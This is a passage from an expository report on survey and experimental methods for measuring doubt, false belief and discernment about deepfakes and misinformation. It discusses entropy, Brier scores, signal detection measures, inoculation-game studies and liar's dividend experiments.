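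Researchers still dispute how much people know when they answer "don't know". Shen and colleagues cite studies finding that these people know very little, and others arguing that they know a lot and that the amount varies between kinds of people. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021) covers 161 questions from 11 surveys. Across these questions, the share of people answering "don't know" explained about half of the variation in how confident everyone else was on average. A rise in "don't know" answers may therefore be a sign that people who still give a definite answer have become less sure of it too.

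Indifference is harder to detect with a fixed set of answers. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of online comments about footage from Sudan, has a separate label for people who thought it irrelevant whether the footage was real. In a survey without such an option, these people might well tick "don't know". The study's label "distrusting", however, covers both doubt about the footage and doubt about the story told with it. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) asked 601 people to write down their thoughts after watching a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi. Those who distrusted a plausible deepfake mostly thought that Pelosi was insincere, and may have believed that the video was real. When the deepfake showed her saying implausible things, people also doubted the footage itself. A survey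 question about "the video" should therefore specify whether it asks if the recording is authentic or if the speaker is telling the truth.

### What a midpoint conceals

Many surveys ask people how far they agree with a statement, and treat "neither agree nor disagree" as the middle of the scale. Martinsson (2021) lists reasons earlier researchers have found for choosing the midpoint, including ambivalence, indifference, little interest in the topic and lack of knowledge. The paper *Neither agree nor disagree* adds politeness, as when a respondent avoids an answer the interviewer might find unacceptable.

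*Middle alternatives revisited* reports a British study that asked people why they had chosen the middle answer. Interviewers asked each of 3,113 people one of three questions: how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to lead in nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweigh its dangers. They then asked anyone who answered "neither" whether they held a view "right in the middle" or had no opinion. Of those people, only 16, 13 and 25 percent, respectively, said they held a middle view. On the first question, 30 percent of the sample had said they were neither satisfied nor dissatisfied, but only about 5 percent of the sample were neutral.

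Most of the others had no opinion and apparently didn't want to admit it. Among people without an opinion, those who claimed more interest in politics or science were more likely to choose the midpoint. In a second survey, printing "don't know" on the answer card led 7 percent more people to choose it on the European Commission question, but they came from the satisfied and dissatisfied answers, and just as many people as before chose the midpoint. The researchers had deliberately picked obscure topics and asked about them face to face, so a midpoint answer is probably less likely to mean "no opinion" in an online survey about a famous recording.

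People who know nothing about a subject can also choose the moderate answers around a midpoint. When Pew Research Center let Americans and Australians say that they had never heard of a world leader, this option tended to draw answers from the moderate categories.

An evaluator who has to use a scale can at least label the midpoint clearly. Grohmann and colleagues labelled theirs "undecided", which is a much better description than "neither agree nor disagree" of someone who can't tell whether a video is genuine.

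### Confidence that doesn't last

A separate confidence rating can distinguish a guess from a firm belief if people report their certainty accurately. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, tested this by asking the same people the same questions again weeks or months later. People who had been 100 percent certain of a correct answer gave it an average probability of about 0.95 the second time, while those who had been equally certain of a wrong answer gave it only about 0.75.

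In one question, Graham asked whether there was a recording from before Donald Trump's presidency in which he described kissing and groping women who had not agreed to it. The recording is authentic, and about 79 percent of respondents correctly answered that there was. Those who denied it were 77 percent sure on average, but when Graham asked again, they gave their original answer an average probability of only about 53 percent, barely better than chance. A survey with only one round would have counted them as rejecting the evidence. Most seem to have been guessing, so their answers are closer to uncertainty than to false belief.

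People may have changed their minds in the months between some of the surveys, so Graham also measured belief a second time within the same survey, using bets. A respondent picks the answer she thinks is right, then chooses repeatedly between a lottery ticket that wins if her answer is correct and one with a fixed chance of winning, such as 8 in 10. If she prefers her answer to an 8 in 10 chance but prefers a 9 in 10 chance to her answer, she must think her answer is between 80 and 90 percent likely to be correct. With up to $100 at stake, she also has a reason not to give a false answer just to support her party. The pattern held with this measure too.

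Training can make confidence ratings more reliable. Graham had respondents read four short stories about a person answering a question on petrol prices, guess how certain that person was, and then learn which rating fitted best. The exercise took 60 to 90 seconds and made wrong answers about 40 percent more stable over time.

### Probabilities and the trouble with 50 percent

A stated probability records in one number which way a person leans on a claim and how confident they are, but answers of 50 percent are hard to interpret. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) explain in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* that when people can write in any number, too many write 50, because they have the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind and mean that they have no idea. Showing an explicit scale from 0 to 100 percent makes this less common.

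A follow-up question can reduce the ambiguity of an answer like 50 percent, though not eliminate it. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then asked whether each figure was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. People who answered 50 percent were more likely than others to say they didn't know. Whatever the number, figures from people who said they didn't know were also less closely related to their age and illnesses, and so were less informative.

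Researchers could instead let people mark a range. Someone who says "between 45 and 55 percent" has presumably thought about the matter, while someone who says "between 5 and 95" is admitting to having almost no idea. In the experiments in *Capturing Richer Information* (2020), people marked wider ranges when they could see less of the relevant information, although the ranges were still too narrow for how little they knew.

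For a single claim, the best of these options is to ask participants for a probability on a visible scale from 0 to 100 percent, then ask whether their figure is an estimate or a way of saying "I don't know". Asking some participants again a few weeks later would show how firm their answers were.

### Two numbers for one claim

Once people have stated probabilities, an evaluator can score them for uncertainty and for error. *Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If *p* is the probability that a person gives to a claim, her entropy is:

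entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The entropy of a person's belief about a claim is zero when she is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when *p*, the probability she gives the claim, is 0.5. At *p* = 0.9, it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. It is the same at 0.1, because entropy doesn't depend on which way she leans.

The *Brier score* measures error. It is the squared distance between her probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

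Brier score = (*p* − truth)²

A perfect answer scores 0 and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. For a true claim, such as that the mayor's recording is authentic, the two measures give:

| Belief in the true claim | Entropy (bits) | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

A resident whose credence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 has become uncertain, and both measures rise. One whose credence falls to 0.1 has acquired a false belief. Her entropy is the same at 0.1 as it was at 0.9, so an evaluator who used entropy alone would find no change.

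The Brier score alone can mislead too. Suppose 100 residents each give a true claim a probability of 0.9. If all of them fall to 0.5, their average Brier score rises from 0.01 to 0.25. If instead 30 fall to 0.1 and the other 70 don't move, the average is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01, which is also 0.25, even though most residents are no less sure than before and 30 now believe a falsehood. Average entropy distinguishes the two cases, because it rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit in the first and stays at 0.47 in the second.

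Evaluators should therefore report average entropy and the average Brier score together, each as a difference from the comparison group. If both rise, people have become less sure and less accurate. If only the Brier score rises, they have moved towards a false belief without becoming less sure. If entropy rises while the Brier score falls, they have become less sure but more accurate. For example, when belief in a false claim drops from 0.9 to 0.5, entropy rises and the Brier score improves from 0.81 to 0.25.

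Neither the Brier score nor entropy separates warranted from unwarranted doubt. In the earlier example of the bribed politician, a careful viewer's belief that he took the bribe fell from 0.98 to 0.75 when fakes became common. Her entropy rose from about 0.1 to 0.8 bits and, if he did take the bribe, her Brier score worsened from almost zero to 0.06, although she had reasoned perfectly. A viewer whose belief fell to 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, and only the 0.19 above the careful viewer's score would reflect poor reasoning.

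A study that recorded only "yes", "no" and "don't know" can't use these formulas without inventing a probability for each answer. It can still report how the shares of correct and "don't know" answers changed. Compared with the full Obama video, the four-second clip lowered the share of correct answers by 5.6 percentage points and raised the share of "don't know" answers by 7.6 points.

To encourage honest answers, some researchers pay participants according to their Brier scores, a method called the *quadratic scoring rule*. But a person who dislikes risk can secure a middling payment by answering closer to 50 percent, which makes her look less certain than she is. Graham's lottery tickets avoid this problem because the prize is fixed and only the chance of winning it varies.

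### When the average is 0.5

An average belief of 0.5 might seem to describe an uncertain public, but it is equally consistent with a public in which nobody is uncertain. Each of these groups has 100 people judging a true claim:

| Group | Average belief | Average entropy (bits) | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 50 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
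| 50 at 1 and 50 at 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last group consists of two camps, each certain that the other is wrong. More information might help the first group, but the last group is unlikely to welcome it. To tell the groups apart, an evaluator must calculate each person's entropy and then average the results, because the entropy of the average belief is 1 bit for all three.

The Brier scores differ because disagreement adds to average error. For a true claim:

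average Brier score = (1 − average belief)² + (standard deviation of beliefs)²

The first part is 0.25 in every row. The second is zero when everyone agrees, 0.16 when people are split between 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 when they are split between 1 and 0.

The same ambiguity affects published results. In Grohmann and colleagues' experiment, participants rated whether a clip was manipulated on a scale from 1 ("not technically manipulated") to 7 ("technically manipulated"), with 4 as "undecided". Those who read one politician's false claim that the clip was a deepfake gave it an average rating of 4.12, with a standard deviation of 1.32. An even split between 1 and 7 would have produced a standard deviation of about 3, so these participants had not divided into two certain groups. But most of them may have been undecided, or they may have leaned mildly in opposite directions. Only the number of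 people who chose each rating would show which.

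## Scoring belief in true and false claims together

Entropy and the Brier score describe a person's belief about one claim. If that claim is false, a good judge and someone who disbelieves everything look alike. Suppose a test shows people 20 fabricated recordings, and after a training course they reject 18 instead of 12. They may have got better at recognising fabrications, or they may have started rejecting recordings of every kind. To tell which, the test needs authentic recordings rather than more fabrications, because people who had merely grown suspicious would reject more of the authentic ones too.

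### Hits and false alarms

A test that mixes true and false items gives two proportions. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of true items that people call true. The *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of false items that they call true. The simplest discernment score is H − F. When people rate items on a scale instead, researchers subtract the average rating of the false items from the average rating of the true ones.

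A method called *signal detection theory* separates discernment from response bias, such as a cynic's doubt about everything. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces it to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. The theory assumes that each item gives a person some impression of how true it is. True items tend to give a stronger impression, but impressions of both kinds vary and overlap. The person calls an item true if the impression passes some threshold. If impressions of true and false items follow bell curves of equal width, two formulas describe her:

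d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

Here z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion *p* of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. d′ ("d prime") measures discernment as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions of true and false items. It is zero for someone who can't tell them apart. The score c measures response bias. It is zero when a person makes both kinds of error at the same rate, positive when she leans towards calling items false, and negative when she leans towards calling them true. Some writers, including Stafford, define a hit as correctly calling a false item false, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.

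In Tan and colleagues' photograph experiment, H was 0.642 and F was 0.346, which gives a d′ of about 0.76 and a c of about 0.02. As a group, people were poor at telling the pictures apart but showed almost no bias toward either answer.

Researchers increasingly test belief in true items as well as false ones. Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers (2026), in *The Role of News Consumption in (Mis)Information Identification*, scored discernment and bias separately for 19,037 people in 19 countries. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, used true and false claims to test labels on AI-generated images. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, used real and fake news to test conversations with a chatbot.

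### A fall in false belief without better judgement

Suppose a campaign warns people about deepfakes, and researchers test them before and after it:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate, H | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| False alarm rate, F | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Gap, H − F | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Discernment, d′ | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Response bias, c | 0 | 0.39 |

The "after" scores come from z(0.55) = 0.126 and z(0.18) = −0.915. Their difference, d′, is 1.04, and c is −(0.126 − 0.915) ÷ 2, or 0.39.

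After the campaign, people accept 12 percentage points fewer of the false items, down from 30 to 18 percent, and 15 percentage points fewer of the true ones. They are no better at telling true from false, and have become readier to call everything false. A test with only false items would show only the first drop, and the campaign's organisers would probably call the campaign a success.

### When most of what people see is true

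The harm from that extra suspicion depends on how many true and false items people see. If they see 95 true items and 5 false ones, they now wrongly doubt about 14 more true items (95 × 0.15) and believe 0.6 fewer false ones (5 × 0.12). Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, take up a similar argument that Altay made with Acerbi and Mercier in 2022. Most people see much more true news than false news, so even if they rejected true items and accepted false ones at the same rate, rejecting true news would do more to make their beliefs inaccurate.

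The campaign would reduce total errors only if more than about 56 percent of items were false. If half were false, as in Farid's estimate, people would doubt 7.5 more true items in every 100 and believe 6 fewer false ones.

However, counting errors treats them as equally harmful, when believing one rare falsehood can do more harm than doubting many truths. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham) mentions a surge of poisonings in Iran early in the COVID-19 pandemic, linked to a false belief that drinking alcohol disinfectant could prevent or treat the virus. Avoiding that belief would have been well worth doubting a dozen true reports about football transfers. With 95 true items and 5 false ones, the campaign does more good than harm if believing a false item is at least 24 times as harmful as doubting a true one (14.25 ÷ 0.6).

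Doubting the truth can be dangerous too. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argue that rejecting the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines is more harmful than believing that 5G towers cause the disease, because the first leads people to refuse vaccines and the second leads them to vandalise towers. The cost ratio therefore has to be based on the particular claims in the test. A ratio of 24 is plausible for health emergencies but hard to believe for ordinary political news.

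Signal detection theory also gives the response bias that would do the least harm:

best c = ln[(share false × cost of believing a false item) ÷ (share true × cost of doubting a true item)] ÷ d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If 5 percent of items are false, both errors are equally bad and d′ is 1.05, the best c is about −2.8, which means accepting almost everything. A c of zero would be best only if believing a false item were 19 times as bad as rejecting a true one. A neutral or positive c therefore doesn't prove whether a person's doubt is warranted.

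### Graded answers and the area under the curve

With yes-or-no answers, researchers see only one threshold. Ratings reveal several. Suppose people rate items from 1 ("certainly false") to 4 ("certainly true"):

| Rating | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True items | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| False items | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

A researcher could count only the 4s as "true", or the 3s and 4s, or everything except the 1s. Each choice gives a different pair of rates:

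| Ratings counted as "true" | H | F | H − F | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.03 | −0.77 |

All three rows describe the same answers, yet the gap H − F varies between 0.30 and 0.40 while d′ hardly moves. This is a serious weakness of the gap. If trusting people moved from the bottom row to the middle one, their belief in false items would fall by 30 points and their belief in true items by only 20. They would seem to have become better at telling true items from false ones, although they had only become more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that misinformation researchers have made this mistake by treating a bigger fall in belief for false news than for true news as evidence of skill.

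Plotting H against F for every cut-off produces a *receiver operating characteristic* curve, or ROC curve. Someone who guesses produces a straight diagonal line, and the better people discern, the further the curve bows above it. The *area under the curve*, or AUC, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discernment. The usual way to calculate it is to join neighbouring points with straight lines and add up the areas beneath:

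area of each strip = ½ × (H₁ + H₂) × (F₂ − F₁)

The strips for the ratings above are 0.02, 0.11, 0.24 and 0.38, which add up to 0.75. A true item picked at random therefore has a 75 percent chance of being rated higher than a false item picked at random, counting a tie as half.

Unlike d′, the AUC doesn't assume bell curves of equal width. When that assumption is wrong, d′ can be badly misleading. Suppose that impressions of false items have a standard deviation of 1, and that impressions of true items average 1.5 higher, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A person whose threshold is at the average for false items has an H of 0.84, an F of 0.50 and a d′ of 1.0. If she raises her threshold by 1, H falls to 0.63, F falls to 0.16 and d′ rises to 1.33. The higher d′ makes her look more discerning, although only her threshold has moved. The area under the full curve is about 0.80 in both cases.

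So the AUC is the better summary when people give graded answers and their impressions of true items may vary more or less than their impressions of false ones. This might happen if a researcher compared two famous news stories with a varied collection of fabrications. With yes-or-no answers there is only one cut-off, so the area is ½ + (H − F) ÷ 2, which adds nothing to the gap and has all its faults. A scale with few points also makes the area too small, because the straight lines joining the plotted points run below the true curve.

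Neither the AUC nor d′ measures blanket doubt. If an AI model's messages made readers suspicious of every recording without changing how well they told real from fake, both scores would stay the same. To detect that harm, an evaluator also has to report a measure of bias.

### The dispute over inoculation games

*Psychological inoculation* exposes people to weakened examples of misinformation, or of the techniques behind it, in the hope that they will resist the real thing later. In the browser game *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes building a following as creators of fake news, and earn badges for techniques such as impersonation and trolling. *Go Viral!* is a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing. One of these studies collected ratings of true headlines but didn't report them, and another left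 them out of its main analysis.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data from five of these papers. They measured discernment with the AUC and response bias with an index called B″D, which doesn't assume bell curves either. It runs from −1 (everything is true) to 1 (everything is false), and in the example of the deepfake campaign it would rise from 0 to 0.58. They compared scores before and after in eight groups that had played one of the games and five control groups that had played Tetris or nothing. The changes, in standard deviations, were:

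| | Inoculation games | Control groups | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discernment (AUC) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Lean towards "false" (B″D) | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Chance could easily account for the difference in discernment, but not for the difference in bias. In one experiment, with 58 *Bad News* players, AUC averaged 0.88 both before the game and in the tests after it, while B″D rose from −0.16 to 0.14. The original researchers had reported this experiment as evidence that the game helps people spot misinformation. The pooled result still doesn't rule out that the games modestly improve discernment, because the reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4.

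The largest study in the reanalysis, with 13,564 players, did show a small gain, from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of headlines. The researchers had invented the three false ones but taken the two true ones from major news events. Players were already so sure of the true headlines that a general rise in suspicion could hardly reduce their confidence in them.

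A rise in B″D or c could mean that players started to demand more evidence before calling a headline true, or that all headlines began to seem less true to them. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that either change would produce the same data. The second would be more worrying to anyone concerned about lost trust.

Two later experiments support the critics. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports on four teams of students at the University of Victoria in Canada that each repeated one of the original studies with more true tweets, using 353 participants in all. *Bad News* lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51, and the AUC didn't change.

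An Indian study of 1,002 people stood out because discernment had improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone had seen one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may simply have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues, two of whom had done the reanalysis, followed up by having 150 Indian participants play the game and swapping the two sets for about half of them. They detected no change in discernment or bias. Discernment didn't improve even among people who saw the headlines in the original order, so an easier second set can't fully explain the earlier result. The sample was big enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but not a much smaller one.

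The inoculation researchers first responded by changing the games. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) acknowledged the worry about real news and added a short exercise in which players rated headlines and learned whether they were right. Across six experiments, players who got this feedback were better at telling real news from misinformation than players who didn't. In the four experiments run inside the games, the gain came mainly from recognising real news. Those four experiments did not assign players at random, and Seabrooke and colleagues consider the effects negligible.

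In October 2025, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues published a broader reply, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos consistently improved discernment and did not make people more suspicious in general. The reanalysis covers much more data than the critics had and uses the kind of analysis they had asked for. Stafford's main reservation is that all 33 experiments come from the inoculation researchers' own group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise, combining them doesn't remove it. Stafford still moved towards thinking that inoculation works.

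The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The critics studied two games, mostly in early trials, where the drop in belief in false news looks largely like increased doubt. Simchon and colleagues also included videos and a wider set of experiments, so inoculation in general may well improve discernment. Other laboratories would have to test whether it does, using headlines that the inoculation researchers didn't choose.

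### Whether people doubt too much or believe too much

Pfänder and Altay asked whether people more often believe false news or doubt true news when nobody has trained or warned them. They pooled 303 results from 67 papers, in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of news that, in most cases, fact-checkers had found to be false. On average, people rated the true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations, and they rated it higher in 298 of the 303 results.

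Pfänder and Altay found that people doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news. They measured how far ratings of true news fell below the top of the scale and how far ratings of false news rose above the bottom. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and before weighting for study size, true news averaged 0.60 and false news 0.36, so the errors were 0.40 and 0.36. In the full analysis, the error on true news was larger by 0.32 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.39.

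People varied around that average. Of the 42,074 people whose individual answers Pfänder and Altay had, 59 percent leaned towards doubt and 35 percent towards belief. People clearly leaned towards doubt when the news went against their political side (0.58). When it suited their side, the score was −0.20, which is too close to zero to be sure of the direction.

The lean also varied with the response scale. It was 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale, about 0.22 in those with yes-or-no answers, and almost zero in those with a seven-point scale. The scale may not be the cause, since these studies differed in other ways too, but a result that disappears with a change of scale isn't a stable fact about human judgement. Part of the lean also comes from people who gave true news a favourable rating but not the highest one, because the method counts their caution as error.

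A bigger problem is that most of the studies used false stories that fact-checkers had debunked, which may be easier to recognise than the falsehoods people usually meet. In three of the papers, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them, and had people judge them soon afterwards. In those papers, which account for 53 results and 10,170 Americans, people were worse at telling true news from false, and the lean reversed, so that they believed false news more than they doubted true news.

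Pfänder and Altay conclude that there may be more room to increase acceptance of true news than to reduce acceptance of false news. The small and unstable lean supports this only weakly. The prevalence argument supports it better, because it holds even if people reject true news as often as they accept false news. The data can't show that deepfakes made anyone more doubtful, because the studies recorded how people judged news at one moment, not what had made them suspicious.

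### Choices that change the answer

Overall accuracy is a poor score unless the test has the same mix of true and false items that people meet in life. Many studies of *Bad News* used far more false items than true ones, such as 18 false headlines and 3 true ones. On a test with that mix, the share of correct answers in the deepfake campaign example would rise from 70 percent to 78 percent. With 95 true items and 5 false ones, it would fall from 70 percent to 56 percent. The formulas for d′ and c don't involve the mix, but people may notice it and adjust their answers. Graham and colleagues' participants were suspicious even before the game, which may have been justified, since 24 of the 32 tweets were false.

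H is also unreliable when there are only a few true items. With three, each person's hit rate can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. A rate of 0 or 1 makes d′ infinite, so researchers commonly add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of true items. Someone who accepts all three true headlines then gets an H of 3.5 ÷ 4, or 0.875, which is well below 1 because the test was short.

Famous true stories hide a rise in doubt, as they probably did in the largest *Bad News* study. Obscure ones can exaggerate it, because people judge them mostly by their general level of suspicion. The difficulty of the items also matters. In a study of *Go Viral!*, discernment improved a week after the game, but it also improved in people who had played Tetris. The follow-up test used new items, and the average gap between ratings of true and false news was 2.98 points on the seven-point scale, compared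 with 2.37 in the first test. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the new items were easier. Assigning items to the two tests at random would prevent this, and drawing the true ones from material in circulation would make the result easier to apply outside the experiment.

A yes-or-no question makes doubt hard to measure because it forces people who have become unsure to pick a side. If they choose "false", H falls just as it would if they had come to believe that an authentic recording was fake. A scale with a midpoint labelled "unsure" avoids this if the researcher reports H for two cut-offs, one just above the midpoint and one just below it. In the earlier example of the mayor, acceptance of the authentic recording fell by 30 points while the total rejecting it stayed the same, so H falls by 30 points at the upper cut-off and doesn't change at the lower one. If more residents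 had come to reject the recording instead, H would have fallen at both cut-offs.

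## Testing whether real evidence can be dismissed as fake

A test that mixes true and false items measures how well people judge evidence in general. But a politician who calls an authentic recording a deepfake only needs people to doubt that one recording, or to keep supporting him despite it. To test whether such a claim works, researchers show participants a real scandal, followed by a randomly chosen response from the politician. They then ask about support for the politician, belief in the scandal and trust in the media. The liar's dividend is the extra support the politician gets by making the false claim instead of giving another response, so its size depends on which response is used for comparison.

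### One scandal, several responses

Schiff and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind, with 15,287 American adults. Each participant saw one of four real scandals in which a politician had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* names the politicians as Jesse Jackson, John Murtha, Tim James and Todd Akin. The researchers chose people who no longer held or sought office, so that the study couldn't affect an election. Some participants watched a short clip of the remarks, and others read a report based on its transcript.

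The researchers wrote the politicians' responses themselves and told participants so at the end. In two of the responses, the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation or, after a clip, that the clip was a deepfake:

- *Informational uncertainty* suggested that it is hard to know what is true these days. One model for it was the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad, who dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days".
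- *Oppositional rallying* blamed the politician's opponents. One model for it was Jim Fouts, an American mayor who accused his opponents of releasing "phony tapes" of him.

Participants rated their agreement with eight statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Four were about supporting the politician (in general, against critics, with a vote and with a donation), two about believing the story and two about trusting the media.

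| Study | Date | Participants | Form of the scandal | Other responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | February 2021 | 2,503 | Text or video | None |
| 2 | Spring 2021 | 2,518 | Text | None |
| 3 | October 2021 | 2,996 | Text | Apology or plain denial |
| 4 | November 2022 | 4,432 | Text or video | None |
| 5 | November 2022 | 2,838 | Text | None |

### More support after text than after video

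Both strategies worked against text evidence. Across the four studies in which the comparison group read no response, pleading uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and rallying raised it by 0.21. In Study 1, 44 percent of people who read no response disagreed that they would support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a false claim of misinformation.

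Most of these lost opponents did not become supporters. The supplement gives the full spread of answers for independents in Study 5:

| "I would support the politician" | No response | Uncertainty | Rallying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagree | 53% | 35% | 32% |
| Midpoint | 31% | 44% | 47% |
| Agree | 16% | 21% | 20% |

Opposition fell by about 20 points, but agreement rose by only four or five. The midpoint response accounted for the rest of the change. That may be enough for a politician to survive a scandal, since people who no longer oppose him are less likely to vote him out.

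The rallying message raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people from the opposing party, though Schiff and colleagues had expected it to work mainly on the politician's own party. Contrary to another of their predictions, independents did not respond most to the plea of uncertainty.

Only one of the four comparisons involving video showed a gain. Neither strategy worked in Study 1. In Study 4, rallying raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but pleading uncertainty again failed. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 percent in Study 1 to 8 percent in Study 4, which could have made the claim that a video was fake more plausible. But Study 4 also took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different and much more attentive panel. The experiments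 can't show which of these differences mattered.

The results for text and video are also not fully comparable, because the politician made a different claim in each case. He only had to deny that a written report was true, but after a clip he had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake of him. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that people may find the deepfake claim less plausible in itself. If so, the wording of the denial explains part of the apparent strength of video.

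A fact-check may cancel the gain in support. In Study 2, some participants read the plea of uncertainty and then a statement from a non-partisan organisation confirming that the politician had made the remarks. Support was 0.08 standard deviations above the comparison group's among participants who read the plea without the fact-check, and 0.01 below it among those who read both. But the 0.08 gain was barely distinguishable from chance, and people rarely see a real fact-check seconds after the denial.

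### Did people doubt the story?

If the false claims worked by creating doubt, belief in the scandal should have fallen. In Studies 1, 2 and 4 it didn't detectably change. But one of the statements used to measure belief was "I believe the story about the politician", which could also refer to the politician's own account. In Study 5, the researchers quoted the remark and asked whether the politician "really said" it. Agreement was 44 percent among people who read no response, 36 percent after the plea of uncertainty and 35 percent after the rallying message. More people also chose the midpoint, so at least some of the lost belief seems to have become uncertainty rather than belief that the politician was innocent.

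Schiff and colleagues treat this result cautiously because it depends on one question in one study. They had planned to compare each person's belief before and after the response, but they reported only the later question because its wording was clearer. The planned analysis gave similar results.

They also predicted, wrongly, that pleading uncertainty would spread people's answers out and so increase the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of belief. In Study 1 the variance was 0.83 after the plea and 1 without it, a difference that could be chance. They realised that people with firm views who become unsure move towards the middle of the scale, which brings the answers closer together. An evaluator looking for induced uncertainty should therefore count how many people move to the middle.

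Doubt probably doesn't fully explain the extra support. In Study 2, 42 percent of people who accepted the politician's claim said it had affected their support, compared with 8 percent of those who didn't accept it. Yet accepting the claim was unrelated to belief in the scandal. Some people may have liked a politician who fought back, or who seemed to share their distrust of the media. A rise in support is therefore poor evidence of doubt unless researchers also measure belief.

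### What the denial is compared with

In Study 3, everyone read a politician's response: a false claim of misinformation that pleaded uncertainty, a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation, or an apology. These are the differences from the apology group, in standard deviations:

| Response | Support | Belief in the scandal | Trust in the media |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claim of misinformation | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.12 |
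| Plain denial | +0.04 (could be chance) | −0.25 | −0.09 |

Most of the 0.33 gap in belief probably comes from the apology raising belief rather than the false claim lowering it, because an apology confirms that the scandal happened. That would explain why the gap is much bigger than in the other studies. On the same belief questions, the false claims had made no detectable difference when the comparison group read nothing. The gap in media trust probably has the same cause, since an apology also confirms that the media reported the story correctly. In the four other studies, false claims didn't lower trust in the media compared with silence.

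Politicians could deny things long before deepfakes, so a plain denial is the best comparison for testing whether the dividend depends on living in an age of fakes. Claiming misinformation produced 0.06 standard deviations more support than a plain denial, but the reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.15. The true advantage could therefore be zero, or larger than the 0.10 gain over an apology.

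Even if both kinds of denial worked equally well, that wouldn't prove that fakes are irrelevant. Schiff and colleagues point out that people who know about fakes may also have become more receptive to plain denials. To test this, researchers would need to vary how common participants think fakes are, as well as what the politician says. If both kinds of denial worked better on people who thought fakes were common, fakes would be helping even liars who don't mention them.

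Silence is a more natural comparison for measuring doubt, but it isn't always neutral. Suppose a careful viewer gives a 0.75 probability that a politician took a bribe after seeing a video of it. She thinks that an innocent politician would deny the accusation 95 percent of the time and stay silent 5 percent of the time, while a guilty one would deny it 80 percent of the time and stay silent 20 percent of the time. Her belief in his guilt should then be:

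after a denial: (0.75 × 0.80) ÷ (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.95) = 0.72

after silence: (0.75 × 0.20) ÷ (0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.05) = 0.92

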